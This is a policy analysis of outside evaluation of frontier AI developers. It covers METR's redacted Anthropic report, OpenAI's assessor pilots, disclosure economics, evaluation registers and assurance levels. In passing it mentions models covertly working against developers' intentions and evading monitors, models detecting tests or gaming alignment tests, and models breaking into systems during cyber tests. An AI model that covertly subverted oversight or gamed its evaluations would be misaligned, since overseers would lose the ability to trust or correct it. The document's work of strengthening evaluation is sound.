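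METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public report with the private version. The public report, released in August, said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the central estimate, so nobody could have spotted the problem without the private version.

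The public cannot check most of this. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and say whether a finding depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted by Brinsa). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details.

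These terms gave METR more editorial control than it had over the September summary of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic could edit. Readers can see where text has been redacted, but not where a developer's edits have softened a conclusion. The terms still fell short of the Forum's letter, which would limit redaction to a few critical interests, because Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic's stated reason might well have qualified as protecting intellectual property, but under the letter's rule the company would have had to make that case for each item.

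Redaction mattered much less in METR's earlier report on internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had withheld information important to that report's conclusions. The two reports covered different subjects, and the methods that speed up AI research are probably these companies' most valuable secrets. Evaluators who examine these methods should expect to publish less of what they see.

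### OpenAI's pilots and Altman's promise

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz and the assessors' own announcements describe their tasks.

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards notice? | Six people for four months; selected released and unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems |
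| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal during training? | Model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Versions of the model saved during the run, and records of its behaviour |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Six weeks; a handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |

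(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with rewards for good results.)

This is much more than outsiders could see a year earlier, and the evaluators are asking good questions. Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert oversight, which it could not establish from a finished model. METR can set its own priorities within the run. But the pilots fall short of what Altman had promised. Transluce states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which nobody forced on OpenAI, but also concludes that they fall short.

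OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling a different promise, the pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with outside evaluators. A company could probably keep that pledge while giving evaluators far less access than an employee has. Mowshowitz considers it significant that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not Altman's statement of 12 September.

#### Talking to staff

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that none could read its internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees point out what an outsider has missed. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any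 substantive conversation.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (*attestation*) or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Attestation has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may misremember or know only part of the story, and a casual remark can look like a company admission in print. But the rule also gives OpenAI a say over testimony about its own conduct. If only a few approved employees could have known a fact, asking OpenAI to confirm it may reveal who talked. Employees who foresee this will be careful about what they mention, and if they don't mention something, Apollo can't ask OpenAI to confirm it or disclose a refusal. The September letter's candid one-on-one conversations would avoid much of this if the evaluator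 could use what it heard as a lead and look for records to confirm it.

OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that there are no standards for embedded evaluations. No standard binds the whole industry, but AEF-1 had existed for almost a year and the letter's five conditions for two months. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its pilot.

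#### What the assessors may publish

Apollo Research will publish two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful, although a company that wants to hide a damaging fact can usually find some confidential detail in it. Apollo also has the right to describe the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", so it can at least report that OpenAI removed something important.

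Transluce has editorial control over its report, with a similar provision for redactions. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This is better than disclosing redactions alone, because a developer can also keep evidence out of a report by never showing it to the evaluator.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will study at least one. This restriction is serious because the main argument for embedding evaluators is that dangers can arise inside the company before a model is released, and the rule keeps the public from learning about those models. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them.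 Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and a customer or regulator cannot see what it decides.

### More evidence for the evaluator, less for everyone else

Developers will show outsiders much more if they can redact what is published. If METR had insisted on publishing all its evidence, Anthropic would probably have withheld its training data and unreleased scores, and METR could not have compared the public and private estimates. Whether the added access justifies the redactions depends on how far readers trust the evaluator.

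Suppose again that 70% of systems are safe and that every evaluation passes 95% of them. An evaluator working from outside passes 20% of unsafe systems and publishes all its evidence, so others can correct it if it goes wrong. An embedded evaluator that works properly passes only 5%, but the developer redacts its evidence. If the embedded evaluator has grown too close to the developer, it passes 60%, and readers can't tell. Let t be the chance that it works properly. The share of unsafe systems that pass is then

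5% × t + 60% × (1 − t)

| Evaluation | Unsafe systems that pass | Chance of safety after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| From outside, with all the evidence published | 20% | 92% |
| Embedded and redacted, t = 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Embedded and redacted, t = 90% | 10.5% | 95% |
| Embedded and redacted, t = 73% | 20% | 92% |
| Embedded and redacted, t = 50% | 32.5% | 87% |

With these invented numbers, the embedded evaluation is better only if readers are at least 73% confident in the evaluator. Deeper access therefore makes conflicts of interest more important. A biased evaluator who publishes everything can do limited harm because others can check the work, but when the evidence is secret, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement and independence. So small gaps in AEF-1, which does not address recent employment, for example, matter more for an embedded evaluator than for someone who tests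 a public model.

Developers can allow both kinds of evaluation. Outsiders can test a released model and publish everything they find while an embedded team examines the records, and any disagreement between their findings would be informative. The Forum's letter asks for embedded evaluations to complement broader access for independent researchers.

### How far disclosing redactions helps

Without METR's notice about the redactions, a reader of the November report might have wrongly thought that the published evidence was all METR had, and concluded that its judgement rested on weak grounds or that nothing more worrying existed. In the notice, METR says where the gaps are and which conclusions depend on them. The notice also puts the developer at a small disadvantage, because journalists can report the redactions, as several did. Readers still have to decide how to interpret a gap whose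 contents nobody will describe.

But readers cannot tell from a notice whether METR weighed the hidden evidence correctly. Much of that evidence was ambiguous, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion. Some redactions were also hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Even with an honest notice, the published evidence can be one-sided. If a developer removed mostly the evidence that pointed to danger, the rest would look more reassuring than the evaluator's conclusion, and critics could accuse the evaluator of alarmism. An evaluator can reduce this problem by stating which way the redacted evidence points, if its agreement with the developer allows it.

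Disclosures of redactions also omit whatever the evaluator agreed not to examine. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, the report had no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether leaving out that evidence was appropriate. A reader who knew only that there were no redactions to discuss could have overestimated how open the report was.

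The better remedy is to let someone else see the hidden evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could read the unredacted report and publish one sentence on whether it supports the conclusion, without revealing any secrets. In the example above, this would raise t, the figure that matters most. The second evaluator would need different funders and no close ties to the first, which is difficult in so small a field. A government institute could also fill this role, and could keep secrets under law. Another option is for redactions to expire. Details that might help a rival in November 2026 will probably be of little use two years later, and publishing them then would let outsiders check METR's judgement and learn how much to trust its next report.

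## Skeptical receivers and the meaning of silence

Anyone who read METR's redacted report on Anthropic could see that evidence was missing. But when a developer leaves a bad result out of a safety report, there is normally no sign of the omission, so receivers have to judge the system without knowing whether a bad result was left out.

In the economics of disclosure, *skepticism* is an inference about what a seller left out. A skeptical receiver asks which sellers would have kept quiet, and values a silent seller at the average quality of that group. A generally distrustful receiver instead discounts everything a seller says. Suppose a developer publishes verified results on hacking and deception but none on biological weapons. A distrustful receiver doubts the two published results, while a skeptical receiver believes them and suspects that the third was bad. Distrust gives the developer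 no reason to publish anything, but skepticism does, because receivers think less of a developer that stays silent.

### How silence unravels

Suppose the quality of products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no seller discloses anything, buyers pay 50 for every product. A seller whose product has a quality of 80 can get a higher price by proving it, and so can every other seller above 50. After they disclose, the remaining products range from 0 to 50, and buyers pay only 25 for them. Sellers between 25 and 50 now disclose too, which lowers the price of the rest to 12.5. This process, called *unraveling*, continues until every seller has disclosed, except perhaps one whose product has a quality of 0.

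The algebra is short. Let T be the quality at which a seller does equally well by disclosing or staying silent. Disclosing earns T, and silence earns the average of everything below T, which is T/2. The two are equal only if

T = T/2

so T must be 0. Nobody has to be honest or public-spirited for this to happen, and no law has to require it.

The economist Sanford Grossman made this argument around 1980. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied it to a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and may hide any of them but cannot lie. The buyer's best response is to assume that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman then does best by disclosing everything.

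Milgrom also considered a buyer who, like most readers of a long safety report, can take in only some of the data. The salesman then presents his most favourable items, so the buyer should assume that the others are no better than the worst one he presented. If a developer's summary gives five of its twenty comparable test results, a skeptical reader should assume that none of the other fifteen is better than the worst of the five.

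### When sellers can stay silent

Unraveling depends on three main premises:

1. Sellers can disclose their evidence for free, and receivers can verify it.
2. Receivers know that the evidence exists.
3. Receivers draw the right conclusion from silence.

Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, give a longer list of assumptions, including that buyers already know how quality varies across the industry. That assumption did not hold for cigarettes. Even a company with a less harmful cigarette had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. An AI developer whose model is only somewhat less dangerous than its rivals' might keep quiet for the same reason.

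*Disclosure may cost something.* The seller may have to pay an evaluator, or may reveal something useful to competitors. If disclosing costs 10, the seller at the threshold earns T − 10 by disclosing, so

T − 10 = T/2

and T is 20. Sellers below 20 stay silent and buyers pay 10 for their products. A seller with a quality of 15 would like buyers to know it, but proving it would leave the seller with only 5.

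*Some sellers may have no evidence.* Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep quiet about information that would not help a competitor, such as earnings forecasts. His answer was that investors can't be sure the managers have any. Suppose that 50 of every 100 sellers have no evidence and no way to prove that they have none. Their products have an average quality of 50. Of the 50 sellers with evidence, T/2 fall below the threshold, with an average quality of T/2. The price of a silent product is the average of both groups, and a seller at the threshold is indifferent when that price equals T:

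T = (50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) / (50 + T/2)

This simplifies to T² + 200T = 10,000, so T is about 41. Sellers with results below 41 withhold them, and buyers can't tell these sellers from those who have no results. A product with a quality of 5 therefore sells for 41. Sellers with no results also get 41, although their products are worth 50 on average.

*Some receivers may reason badly.* Suppose half of them take silence to mean average quality and pay 50, while the other half correctly pay T/2. A seller is equally likely to meet either kind, so

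T = ½ × 50 + ½ × T/2

which gives a T of about 33.

| Departure from the premises | Sellers with evidence who stay silent | Average worth of a silent product | What receivers pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only those at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 10 | Below 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the sellers have no evidence | Below 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Half the receivers take silence as average | Below 33 | 17 | 50 or 17 |

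Costs and missing evidence keep receivers from telling silent products apart, but the price is still right on average. Only the bad reasoning in the last row makes receivers systematically overpay. Silence therefore misleads people more when fewer of them are skeptical.

### Evidence from the laboratory and the cinema

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game. One player, the sender, privately sees a number and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The other, the receiver, guesses it. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses and senders earn more for high ones, so a perfectly skeptical receiver would treat silence as the lowest number.

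Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected receivers to be more trusting withheld more. Withholding was a reasonable response to receivers who did not penalise it.

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens but sometimes withhold it, which allows a test outside the laboratory. In *Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field*, Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2013) studied 1,414 films released widely in the United States from 2000 to 2009. Studios had withheld about a tenth of them. Critics later gave the withheld films an average score of 30 out of 100, and none reached 67, so a moviegoer would have been right to take the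 lack of reviews as a bad sign.

Audiences apparently did not infer that films withheld from critics were worse. After adjusting for quality, budget, advertising, stars and other factors, Brown and colleagues found that withheld films earned 20% to 30% more than films that critics had seen. An earlier paper on 1,303 of these films, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012), put the difference at 10% to 30% and found signs that fans were disappointed. Fans rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of similar quality. The revenue difference was smaller in Mexico, where films typically open later and American reviews are already available.

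This doesn't prove that withholding a film raises its revenue, and Brown and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Studios choose which films to withhold, and may pick those that sell well despite bad reviews, such as an awful film with a great trailer. But studios should then advertise such films heavily, and among withheld films heavy advertising was associated with lower revenue. Many people also may not have noticed the lack of reviews. In that case, the second premise, that people know something is missing, would have failed.

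The share of films that studios withheld from critics rose from about 6% in 2000–2005 to about 18% in 2006–2009, and the revenue difference was clear only in the later years. Brown and colleagues suggest that studios were quicker to learn how little a lack of reviews hurt them than audiences were to learn what it meant.

Buyers of AI systems will probably be less skeptical than they should be. Receivers in the laboratory needed repeated feedback to become skeptical enough, and buyers may not get it. A hospital that gives an AI developer the benefit of the doubt about a missing safety test may never find out whether it was right to, whereas a moviegoer finds out within two hours that a film is bad. Some buyers also won't understand the evidence even when they have it. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) models a market in which a developer can pay to certify a better AI system but only some users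 can interpret the certificate. If too few can, every developer may sell a low-quality system, even though everyone together would be better off if one of them sold a better system.

Evidence also suggests that sellers can be more open than the theory predicts. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma in which standard models could not explain how often companies forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. AI developers publish bad news too, as Anthropic did when its models broke into real systems during cyber tests. If a developer has a record of publishing embarrassing results, a skeptical receiver can reasonably read less into its silence on another subject.

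### An untested model, an unpublished evaluation and a redacted report

A customer who finds no published evaluation of a model can't tell whether nobody tested it or it did badly. This is Dye's problem. How bad a sign the silence is depends on how many models get tested. In the first section's example, 70% of systems are safe, and an honest test passes 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. Suppose developers decide at random whether to have a system tested, then publish every pass and hide every fail.

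| Share of systems tested | Chance that a system with no published result is safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 27% |
| 100% | 11% |

A developer's silence about outside evaluation is almost no evidence of a problem when testing is rare, but it is as bad as a published fail when everyone tests. As outside evaluation becomes more common, receivers should therefore become more suspicious of a model without one, even if the developer's habits have not changed. The table probably understates how suspicious silence from a large developer is, because a company that can easily afford a test has a reason to avoid one if it suspects a problem. Silence is weaker evidence when it comes from a small company that can't pay for a test.

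Evaluators who charge for their work may prefer that some systems stay untested. *Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models a market in which buyers cannot tell untested sellers from those hiding a bad result. A profit-maximising certifier sets a fee at which only some sellers buy a test. Sellers will pay more for a test if they can hide a bad result among the untested, so the certifier can charge more.

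An unpublished evaluation is harder to reason about, because receivers may not know it took place unless it was announced in advance. Apollo Research has promised two reports on OpenAI. If neither appeared, everyone would know they were missing and would want to know why. Silence from Goodfire would mean much less, because nobody expects it to publish much.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. When the test finds low quality, the seller says nothing, and buyers cannot distinguish this from an inconclusive result. AI evaluators often have results they can't interpret, so an inconclusive test will usually be a plausible excuse for silence. It helps if somebody discloses that a test was inconclusive. Anthropic did this when it reported that an outside organisation had refused to assess a model that often said it was being tested,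 so readers did not have to guess whether the assessor had found something worse.

Readers of a redacted report know that something is missing and roughly where, but they may not know whether it was bad news. American companies often redact contracts that they must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. They know what the contracts contain, so Smith thinks the cost of disclosure is the more likely explanation for these gaps. Companies may even want to hide good news, because publishing it can cost more than it earns if it also encourages competitors.

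A developer that found a cheap way to train safer models might redact the method to keep competitors from copying it, even though the method reflects well on the company. A reader who assumes that every redaction hides bad news would be wrong in this case. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when the missing text would not help a competitor or an attacker, such as a sentence on whether the evaluator accepted the developer's conclusion.

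### When secrecy protects security

Some safety findings would help criminals if developers published them in full. If developers often withhold findings for this reason, receivers can no longer assume the worst when a developer is silent.

Dye's model can measure how much this weakens the inference. Suppose a share p of sellers have an innocent reason for silence that they cannot prove, and that their products are of average quality. The other sellers can then hide any result below

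T = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

| Sellers with an innocent reason for silence | Results that the others can hide |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 1% | Below 9 |
| 10% | Below 24 |
| 50% | Below 41 |
| 90% | Below 49 |

The first few sellers with a good reason for silence do the most to weaken silence as evidence of a bad result. If only one seller in a hundred has such a reason, the worst 9% of the others can pretend to have one too. Even a rare and entirely justified security exemption can therefore help sellers with something to hide.

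But security is seldom a reason to hide that an attack worked, even when it may justify hiding the method. An evaluator can report that it defeated the safeguards, how serious this was and whether the developer has fixed the problem, without describing how it did so. Even saying that an attack exists could encourage criminals to look for it, so the evaluator may have to wait for the fix. That justifies delaying the report until a stated date, after which readers can again draw conclusions from silence.

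Someone other than the developer also has to confirm the reason. If developers can explain a gap by writing "security" beside it, those with bad results will do so too. Suppose half of all sellers have a genuine reason for silence, and reviewers who see the hidden material confirm nearly all of these reasons and no false ones. If only 1% of the sellers without confirmation have a genuine reason, the other 99% can hide only results below 9, compared with 41 before. Sellers with confirmed reasons also gain, because receivers now value their products at 50 instead of 41. Developers with good reasons for secrecy should therefore want those reasons checked.

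### Registers and declared redactions

A *register of evaluations* is a public list where evaluators record each evaluation before they begin it. Medical researchers use such registers for clinical trials. An entry for an AI system would name the developer, the evaluator, the version of the system, the question to be answered and the result's due date. The evaluator would later add the result, or a note that it was inconclusive, that the work stopped early or that the developer had blocked publication.

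A register lets receivers distinguish a system that was never tested from one whose test result was not published. In the example where developers have half of all systems tested, a system with no published result has a 56% chance of being safe if there is no register. If a register shows that nobody tested the system, the chance is 70%. If it shows a completed test with no published result, the chance is 11%. This benefits developers who have not hidden anything, because receivers no longer confuse them with those who have.

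The register works only if receivers check it. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the more likely investors are to know whether a company has information, the fewer results the company can withhold. In a simplified version of the earlier example, half the sellers have evidence, and without a register they hide results below 41. The threshold falls to about 28 if half the receivers check the register, and to about 8 if nine in ten do.

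Plain wording would help receivers who are slow to infer that a withheld result is probably a bad one. "Evaluation completed; developer withheld the result" is much harder to mistake for average quality than a blank space. According to Dranove and Jin, restaurants have not usually disclosed their hygiene reports until regulations required it, which suggests that customers infer little from a missing report.

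Evaluators should keep the register, because a developer that kept it could leave out the evaluations it regrets. For this to work, evaluators' contracts must let them announce an evaluation without the developer's permission. Epoch AI's contract for FrontierMath barred it from revealing even that OpenAI was involved. Even with such contracts, the register would not include tests that a developer ran internally first.

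A declared redaction shows readers that part of a report is missing, just as a register shows them when a whole evaluation is. A useful declaration marks the gap and the conclusions that depend on it, as METR's notice did, and also gives the subject of the missing passage, the reason for removing it and who confirmed that reason. A skeptical reader should draw very different conclusions from "two paragraphs on training methods, removed as commercially sensitive" and "the results of three out of nine tests, removed at the developer's request".

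The most serious objection to registers is that they may discourage testing. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2022) compares a seller who gathers evidence secretly with one who does so in public view. In the model, receivers never do better when they can see the seller gathering evidence, and often do worse. The seller would like to commit to gathering no evidence, and being observed makes that commitment credible. When receivers can't observe the seller, it is tempted to run a test secretly and publish a good result, and receivers benefit from the information.

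The running example shows why. Suppose a developer knows no more about its system's safety than the public does, and half of all systems in its market get tested. Without a register, a test can only help the developer. A pass raises receivers' estimate of the chance that the system is safe from 56% to 96%, and if the system fails, the developer can hide the result and the estimate stays at 56%. With a register, the estimate becomes 96% after a pass and 11% after a fail. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average 70%, the same as receivers' estimate for a system that the register lists as untested. The developer would pay for the test and on average gain nothing. Dranove and Jin describe a similar risk from laws that require companies to publish their findings, since a drug company might respond by running fewer studies of side effects.

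Real developers have other reasons to test, such as finding faults before customers do. They also usually know more about their systems than the public does, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang assume that both sides start with the same beliefs. When a well-informed developer with plenty of money declines a test, the refusal is evidence about the system. But the objection is right that a register alone gives developers a reason to stay untested. The remedy is to require both the test and a record of it. Illinois will start requiring audits in 2028, and customers and insurers could require tests without a law by refusing any system the register lists as untested. In Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, receivers cannot commit to such a rule in advance, but a hospital can write one into its purchasing policy.

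## Clear standards: what the verdict is measured against

A hospital that buys only tested AI systems still needs to know what standard those systems met. A standard is *clear* if two competent evaluators with the same evidence would reach the same verdict, and if anyone receiving the verdict can say what it rules out. "The model is acceptably safe" meets neither condition, because evaluators can disagree about what is acceptable and almost no later event would prove the claim false.

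A clear standard can still be a bad one. For example, evaluators would always agree on whether a model's name has fewer than ten letters, but the answer would be useless. A vague standard is worse in that nobody can find out that it is bad. It also helps developers shop for a favourable evaluator, since even honest evaluators will interpret it differently.

### Standards for the system, the method and the evaluator

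A verdict depends on standards for three things:

- *The system.* What must it do, or be unable to do, in order to pass?
- *The test method.* How many attempts does the model get, for example, and who grades them?
- *The evaluator.* What expertise, independence and access does it need? The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is a standard of this kind.

An independent evaluator can follow an excellent method and still produce a useless verdict if nobody has decided what the system must achieve. What the system must achieve also depends on who is asking. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) distinguishes verification, which checks a product against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. A chatbot can meet every item in its developer's specification and still be unfit for use in a hospital.

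A standard is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus, according to the ISO definition in NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026). Voluntary guidelines from a government agency aren't standards in this formal sense, but evaluators can use them in much the same way.

### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose a developer claims that "the model poses low cyber risk". Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly the claim is, what the test measured, and what evidence connects the two. The developer's claim is too vague to answer even the first question. Making it testable takes seven decisions, here with invented numbers:

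1. *Threat.* "Cyber risk" could mean stolen data, a power cut or a model that breaks out of its test environment. The developer chooses one threat, an attacker taking control of a medium-sized company's network.
2. *User.* An expert hacker can do a lot without the model, so the claim has to specify who is using it. The developer chooses a programmer with no training in hacking.
3. *Safeguards.* With safeguards off, a test shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy. With them on, it shows what a customer could do. The developer chooses to leave them on, but the user may try any published way around them.
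4. *Effort.* A model may fail a task after one attempt and succeed after a week of better instructions. The developer allows 40 hours of work and $10,000 of model use per attempt.
5. *Threshold.* The attack must succeed in fewer than 5% of attempts. No experiment can determine this number, because it depends on how much harm people are willing to risk.
6. *Uncertainty.* The evaluator must be 95% confident that the true rate is below the threshold.
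7. *Expiry.* The claim lapses after six months, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its safeguards or the tools it can use.

The claim now reads:

> With its public safeguards on, version 3.1 of the model lets a programmer without hacking training take control of a medium-sized company's network in fewer than 5% of attempts (95% confidence). Each attempt may use up to 40 hours of work, up to $10,000 of model use and any published way around the safeguards. The claim expires after six months, or when the developer changes the model, its safeguards or its tools.

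A reader can now see that the claim does not cover expert attackers, stolen copies, attacks on power grids, or a model that attacks on its own initiative, all of which the original wording seemed to cover.

The decision about effort should include rules for the evaluator as well as a budget. AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union published some in July 2026, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Evaluators often try many prompts and settings to draw out a model's full ability. The network recommends using 70% to 80% of the test items for this and keeping the rest for the final result. Tuning the prompts on the final items, which the network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes, may lead an evaluator to overstate what the model can do on other items.

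The claim is expensive to test because a few attempts leave the true success rate uncertain. If the attack fails in all 20 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, since a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of failing every time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, the evaluator needs 59 attempts without a success, or 93 with only one. At the agreed budget, 59 attempts would take 2,360 hours of work and up to $590,000 of model use. Attacks on one simulated network would also be weak evidence about other networks, so the evaluator needs to test a varied sample of them.

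An expiry date matters because developers keep changing their products. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance after a developer adds a tool or loosens a filter. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds.

NIST accepts that evaluators cannot turn every objective into testable criteria. They probably cannot do so for the claim "The model would never try to undermine human control", because nobody can list all the situations in which it might try.

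### Levels of assurance

Receivers cannot tell from a claim, even a precise one, how hard the evaluator looked for evidence against it. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to convey this.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off; a few private documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
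| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, incident records and staff in several departments | The company's own test results were reproducible, and it followed its release rules for this system | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
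| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything above, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The cost estimates are very rough. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

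At the higher levels, auditors look beyond a single product because they can judge a product correctly and still be wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it happens. The auditor may examine the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs internally. The product may change after the test. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat is given tools and works alone for hours. And a company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights easy to steal, so a thief could run the model without safeguards.

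An assurance level describes the depth of the audit, not the safety of the company. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels are therefore standards for the method and the evaluator, and the standard for the system must come from elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues would judge companies by their own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. If all three are weak, a company could pass at AAL-4 and still be dangerous.

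Real evaluations also don't fit neatly into the levels. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic included interviews and access to internal records, as in AAL-2, but METR did not use the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 includes use of the system under audit. A report that gives its level should therefore also list what the evaluator examined.

### Why access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make evaluations useful now that key AI companies have promised to give outsiders access. In Krywko's (2026) *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor who receives a million documents can get no more done than one who receives none. He wants auditors to have access to people above all, and audit teams whose skills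 match the developers' role by role.

A clear claim also helps an evaluator choose which of the million documents to read. To test the cyber claim above, an evaluator would ask for records of successful attempts to bypass the safeguards, a history of changes to the safeguards, and the company's own hacking tests, and could ignore most of the rest. More importantly, it would know before it started which findings would count against the claim. A team that doesn't know this can spend months inside a company and produce a long description that doesn't support any verdict.

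### How far the official guidance has got

Government bodies have written much more about test methods than about what a safe system must achieve. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comment on a draft guideline and acknowledged that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In February, NIST published statistical methods for stating the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrated them with 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduced a draft four-stage procedure for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals.

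The draft most relevant to the cyber claim is also the newest, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. Its comment period opened on 24 November and runs to 22 February. Uplift is how much a model improves what a person can do, compared with alternatives such as an internet search.

All of these are voluntary guidelines. NIST is also preparing a text on AI testing that could become a formal international standard, but at the end of July it was still an outline. The outline proposes a general framework without technical detail, because NIST thinks the field is changing too fast for anything more specific. Once the text is complete, NIST will submit it to an American committee. The committee may then propose it to the international bodies, which can change it.

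The international network's July guidance is more practical. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they begin, record whether safeguards were on, run each item several times, report error margins and disclose any sign that the model detected that it was being tested. But the guidance covers only existing, automatically graded tests, mostly of what a model knows or can do. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of uplift, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, and the interpretation of results. An evaluator checking the cyber claim would need several of these. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will focus particularly on agents next.

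### Should standards wait for the science?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying and auditing when it comes to the risk that people lose control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she agrees that durably reducing this risk will probably require shared technical standards enforced across the industry. But she argues that companies' current claims about the risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to game them.

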